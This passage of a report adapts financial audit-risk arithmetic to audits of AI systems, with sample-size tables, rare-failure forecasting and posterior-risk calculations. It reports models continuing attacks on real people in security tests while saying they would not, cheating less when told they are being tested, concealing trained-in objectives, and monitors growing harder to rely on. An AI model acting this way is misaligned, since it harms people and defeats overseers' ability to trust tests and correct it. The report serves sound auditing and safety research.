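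EY worked partly under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts. Its equivalent of audit risk is engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially misstated. Engagement risk is likewise made up of inherent, control and detection risk, though some of these may not matter in every engagement. More engagement risk is acceptable in a limited assurance engagement than in a reasonable assurance one.

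Brundage and colleagues extend this idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several model versions, with some safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
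| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to model internals; logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any decision or system | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
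| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible without new technology.

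The levels build on the distinction between limited and reasonable assurance, not on the product of three risks. They have no probabilities attached, so an auditor cannot use "AAL-2" as the detection risk in the formula. But the reasoning is similar. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels where people worry more about the risks, or where a company has strong incentives to cut corners. In the audit risk model, severe consequences are a reason to accept less audit risk, and incentives to cut corners are a reason to assume more inherent and control risk. Both reduce the detection risk an auditor can allow.

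The evidence available at each level in the table also limits how low an auditor can set control risk. At AAL-1 the auditor can test a filter by switching it on and off, but cannot tell whether staff follow the written procedure for approving a release. A procedure that looks sound on paper therefore doesn't justify setting control risk below one at that level.

### An invented scoping example

Suppose an auditor has to divide a limited budget among three claims made by a developer. She accepts an audit risk of 5 percent for each claim. She counts a claim as materially false if it fails in at least 1 percent of ordinary cases, and she expects to see no failures in her tests.

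| Claim | IR | CR | Allowable DR | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coding agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in files | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11% | 219 |
| The chatbot admits to being an AI when users ask | 0.3 | 0.3 | 56% | 59 |
| The translation tool copies drug doses correctly | 0.2 | 1 (untested) | 25% | 138 |

The allowable detection risk for the coding agent is 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.5), or 11 percent. If the agent failed in exactly 1 percent of cases, it would pass all 219 tests about 11 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 219). The other rows follow the same method. The counts assume that the test cases are representative and that the auditor recognises every failure.

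The translation tool has the lowest inherent risk but needs more than twice as many tests as the chatbot, because nobody has tested its safeguards. If the auditor tested them and could justify a control risk of 50 percent, the allowable detection risk would double to 50 percent and she would need only 69 tests of the tool itself.

She might also decide that 5 percent is too much audit risk for the coding agent, because a hijacked agent could do serious damage. If she lowers it to 1 percent, the allowable detection risk falls to about 2 percent and the agent needs 379 tests. The materiality threshold has a larger effect. If failure in one case per thousand were material, every count in the table would rise about tenfold.

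### Who will need such scoping

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier AI developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. Other audits could begin sooner under a voluntary accord that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed with the White House in September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should set up controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the results and make sure someone fixes the problems. The committee's role connects the audit to residual risk.

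The White House has since published deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for the controls in place. The audits have no completion date. An auditor who starts before those standards exist may have little to test the controls against, and would then have to set control risk at one and do more direct testing.

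Mascellino describes the accord without mentioning a required level of assurance, and Desai criticises the accord for not defining who may audit or what independence means. Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in how these terms are defined. These gaps still matter, because a three-week AAL-1 review and a multi-year AAL-3 engagement could both count as an outside audit. The European rules, by contrast, require reasonable assurance on every obligation.

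## How much risk remains when tests of an AI system find nothing?

When tests find no faults in an AI system, the system may be sound, or it may have a fault too rare to appear in so few tests. An auditor can calculate this sampling risk and reduce it by running more tests, but more tests do not reduce non-sampling risk.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

If a system fails in a share p of cases, n independent and representative tests will all miss the failure with probability

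(1 − p)^n

For the financial auditors' sample of 60 and a failure rate of 5 percent, this gives the 4.6 percent from the earlier example. AI auditors often care about much rarer failures. The table keeps the chance of missing the failure at 5 percent:

| Failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
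| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 10 |

As a rule of thumb, n clean tests rule out failure rates above about 3/n. So 2,995 clean tests are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but they would have a 74 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. Over ten million uses, that failure would occur about 1,000 times. This might not matter if the system translated menus, but it would if the system calculated drug doses.

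The formula also requires independent tests. Test writers often produce many variants of one scenario, and a system may handle them all alike. In that case, 2,995 tests built from 100 scenarios provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tests, which would miss a 1-in-1,000 failure about 90 percent of the time.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A passed test can still show how close the system came to failing. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request might produce a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these small probabilities to forecast failures in much larger sets of requests.

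The researchers first estimated how likely each test request was to produce the harmful output. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities, using a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If q is the highest probability among all the requests, −ln(q) should shrink by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of requests.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a failure rate, q, of 0.1 percent and the worst of 1,000 has a failure rate of 1 percent. Then −ln(q) has dropped by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it drops by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will fail 4.6 percent of the time and the worst of 100,000 will fail 13 percent of the time. An auditor who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once might well have seen no failures.

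Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly with models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 generations. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of cases. Across all their forecasts of the worst request, 72 percent were that close. Some of the others were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were so small, though, that the absolute errors averaged under two percentage points. A forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. This happened 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

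The method has two limits for an auditor. Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most 1,000-fold, but going from 2,995 tests to ten million uses means extrapolating more than 3,000-fold. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. The forecasts are therefore probably better suited to ordinary use than to deliberate misuse.

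### Tests that cannot reveal the fault

The PCAOB standard suggests looking for a company's unrecorded purchases in its later payments, where they will show up. An AI auditor also needs to look in the right place, which means watching what a model does instead of asking it how it would behave.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation and compared the models' actions with their answers to direct questions (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

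Six of the seven models frequently continued the attack even though, when asked separately about the same circumstances, they answered that doing so would harm real people. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of evidence to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the target was a real and unrelated person. Its answers became more accurate, but it still continued the attack in every run. An auditor who relied on interviews would have heard the right answers, and asking more questions would not have revealed that the models continued the attack.

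Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never completed an attack. By the formula above, no failures in 100 independent scenarios rules out a failure rate above about 3 percent. But when GPT-5.5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, and seldom that the attack would be harmful or outside its task, so its failure rate might be higher where attacks are easier.

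An auditor may also overlook a failure that a test does reveal. AISI tested an automated cheating monitor on examples its staff had found by hand, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Even the estimated miss rate may be too low, because the examples include only cases that somebody noticed.

### Searches for planted faults

One way to measure non-sampling risk is to plant a fault and see whether auditors find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams that did not know the objective beforehand found it.

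One failure among four teams suggests a miss rate of 25 percent, but with so few teams the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 81 percent. If teams like these missed half of all faults, at least three of the four would still succeed 31 percent of the time. All four also searched for the same fault, so testing even a hundred more teams on it would reveal little about how often auditors miss other kinds.

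In the broader AuditBench study, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. Some models agreed with users who were wrong, and others slanted policy discussions towards Russia's interests. A language model acting as auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right.

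The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. The auditor's success rate on these models averaged 22.2 percent across the tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

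Detection rates varied widely between faults around these averages. Through ordinary conversation, the auditor detected an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. In one group of models, it detected a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs.

Such differences limit how much an auditor gains by repeating a test. Suppose each run has a 70 percent chance of finding any given fault in one half of all faults and a 1 percent chance for any fault in the other half. The average chance is 35.5 percent, as in AuditBench. If every fault had that average chance, 16 runs would miss fewer than one fault in a thousand. With the uneven chances, 16 runs would miss 43 percent of faults. Changing the method can help more than repeating it. In the group where ordinary conversation exposed the bias against regulation once in 16 runs, two of the other tools exposed it 15 times.

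AuditBench's miss rates may not carry over to a real audit. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop in ordinary training, because narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model. The automated auditor also made ten guesses, which made success easier. But it was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might find more. The auditor would have made ten guesses about a sound model too, so the results provide no false-alarm rate for the posterior formula.

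### When the model recognises the test

A model may recognise that someone is probably testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better than usual, the test will show fewer failures than real use would. A falling failure rate may therefore mean that the model is safer, or that the test is missing more failures.

Mythos 5 attempted to complete an attack in 60 percent of runs across AISI's 100 scenarios. The rate was 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, both later Anthropic models. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently attribute the lower attack rates to the models being safer.

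For awareness of being tested to explain the whole fall in the failure rate from 60 to 0.3 percent, Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise about 99.5 percent of the tests and behave well in every one of those. A mixture of better behaviour and greater awareness seems more likely, but the failure rates are not enough to work out how much each contributed.

A small experiment with Anthropic's Fable models shows how the two can combine. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports how often two versions cheated on a task designed to tempt them. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line telling the model the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour.

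| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An auditor who used only the version with the line would think that cheating had fallen by 87 percent between the two models. Without the line, it fell by 40 percent, so the announced test exaggerated the newer model's improvement. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one, rather obvious trap, so its exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

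Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), by examining signals inside the model as well as its written reasoning. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, those signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema takes these figures from Anthropic's report on the model and objects that the company barely estimates whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An auditor needs that estimate to adjust detection risk.

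When a financial auditor cannot examine some of the items in a sample, the PCAOB tells her to ask whether her conclusion would still hold if all of them were wrong. If it would not, she should consider other procedures to get the evidence. An AI auditor could be similarly cautious about tests that the model recognised as tests. If a model recognised 43 percent of 2,995 clean tests, excluding those would leave about 1,707, and the chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure would rise from 5 percent to 18 percent. Even that figure is optimistic, because the tests a model fails to recognise may differ from the rest.

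The auditor may not be able to tell which tests the model recognised. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models adapt their behaviour to the person they appear to be talking to and are somewhat more cautious with employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning but newer ones no longer do.

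Artificial tests can also produce false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to complete an attack in 32 percent of AISI's runs, but in 89 percent of them its reasoning stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It might have acted differently if it had believed the targets were real.

### From a clean result to a posterior risk

The posterior formula combines the miss rate with what the auditor believed before testing. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system has a serious failure after its safeguards have done their work, and that her tests never raise false alarms. The risk that remains after a clean result is:

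Posterior risk = (0.20 × DR) / (0.20 × DR + 0.80)

| Share of failures the tests miss (DR) | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 42% | 10% |
| 75% | 16% |
| 100% | 20% |

The 25 percent row matches the result for Marks's four teams, one of which failed, and the 42 percent row matches the best tool in AuditBench. Tests that miss three quarters of failures reduce the risk only from 20 to 16 percent. To reduce it to 5 percent, the auditor needs tests that miss at most 21 percent of failures, and to reduce it to 1 percent, tests that miss at most 4 percent.

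The remaining risk depends just as much on the prior. If the auditor's prior is 40 percent, a clean result lowers it to 14 percent when the tests miss a quarter of failures and 33 percent when they miss three quarters. New information can change the prior even if every test of the model still comes back clean. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

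Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues qualitatively that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment. It supports this with four claims, including ones based on experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, and rates none of them more strongly than "unlikely". Together, four such claims can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. They would provide weaker support if models had recognised the tests behind several of them, and the report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

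### When detection risk cannot go low enough

If the tests cannot reveal a share f of failures, detection risk has a floor:

DR = f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^n

More tests reduce only the second term. The coding agent in the earlier scoping example had an inherent risk of 90 percent and a control risk of 50 percent, so an audit risk of 5 percent allowed a detection risk of 11 percent. If the tests cannot reveal a quarter of failures, detection risk will stay above 25 percent however many tests the auditor runs. Audit risk will then exceed 11 percent, and the posterior risk after a clean report will be at least 17 percent.

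The auditor could narrow the claim from "the agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in files" to "the agent ignored these kinds of instruction, in these file types, with these tools connected". This lowers the minimum remaining risk only if the new wording excludes the failures her tests could not reveal. A buyer who plans to connect other tools would learn little from the narrower claim.

She could also ask for deeper access. To bring the floor from 25 to 11 percent, the new methods would have to expose more than half of the failures previously out of reach. Access can matter a great deal. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise on ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that prompts and outputs alone were not enough to identify such models. But in AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals raised the success rate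 from 40 to 47 percent on the easiest group of models and lowered it by about four points on models trained more strongly against confessing.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors most need access to staff, because having a million documents is no more useful than having none. Chiodo also wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of real use would be enough, because they do not let anyone anticipate problems.

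The auditor could instead rely more on safeguards. With detection risk at 25 percent, control risk must fall from 50 to 22 percent to meet the target. The risk of a serious failure after safeguards would then be 20 percent, and a clean test result would reduce it to 6 percent, as in the table above. The auditor would have to show that the safeguards catch the failures her own tests miss. Many safeguards depend on a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and reasoning. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, so a monitor that worked on last year's model needs to be tested again on newer ones.

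If none of these steps reduces the risk enough, the auditor should withhold a clean opinion. She may be able to offer limited assurance instead, as long as readers can see that it is a weaker conclusion. She can also publish the number and kind of tests she ran, the failures she found and the conditions she could not examine, and let the buyer decide whether that is enough.
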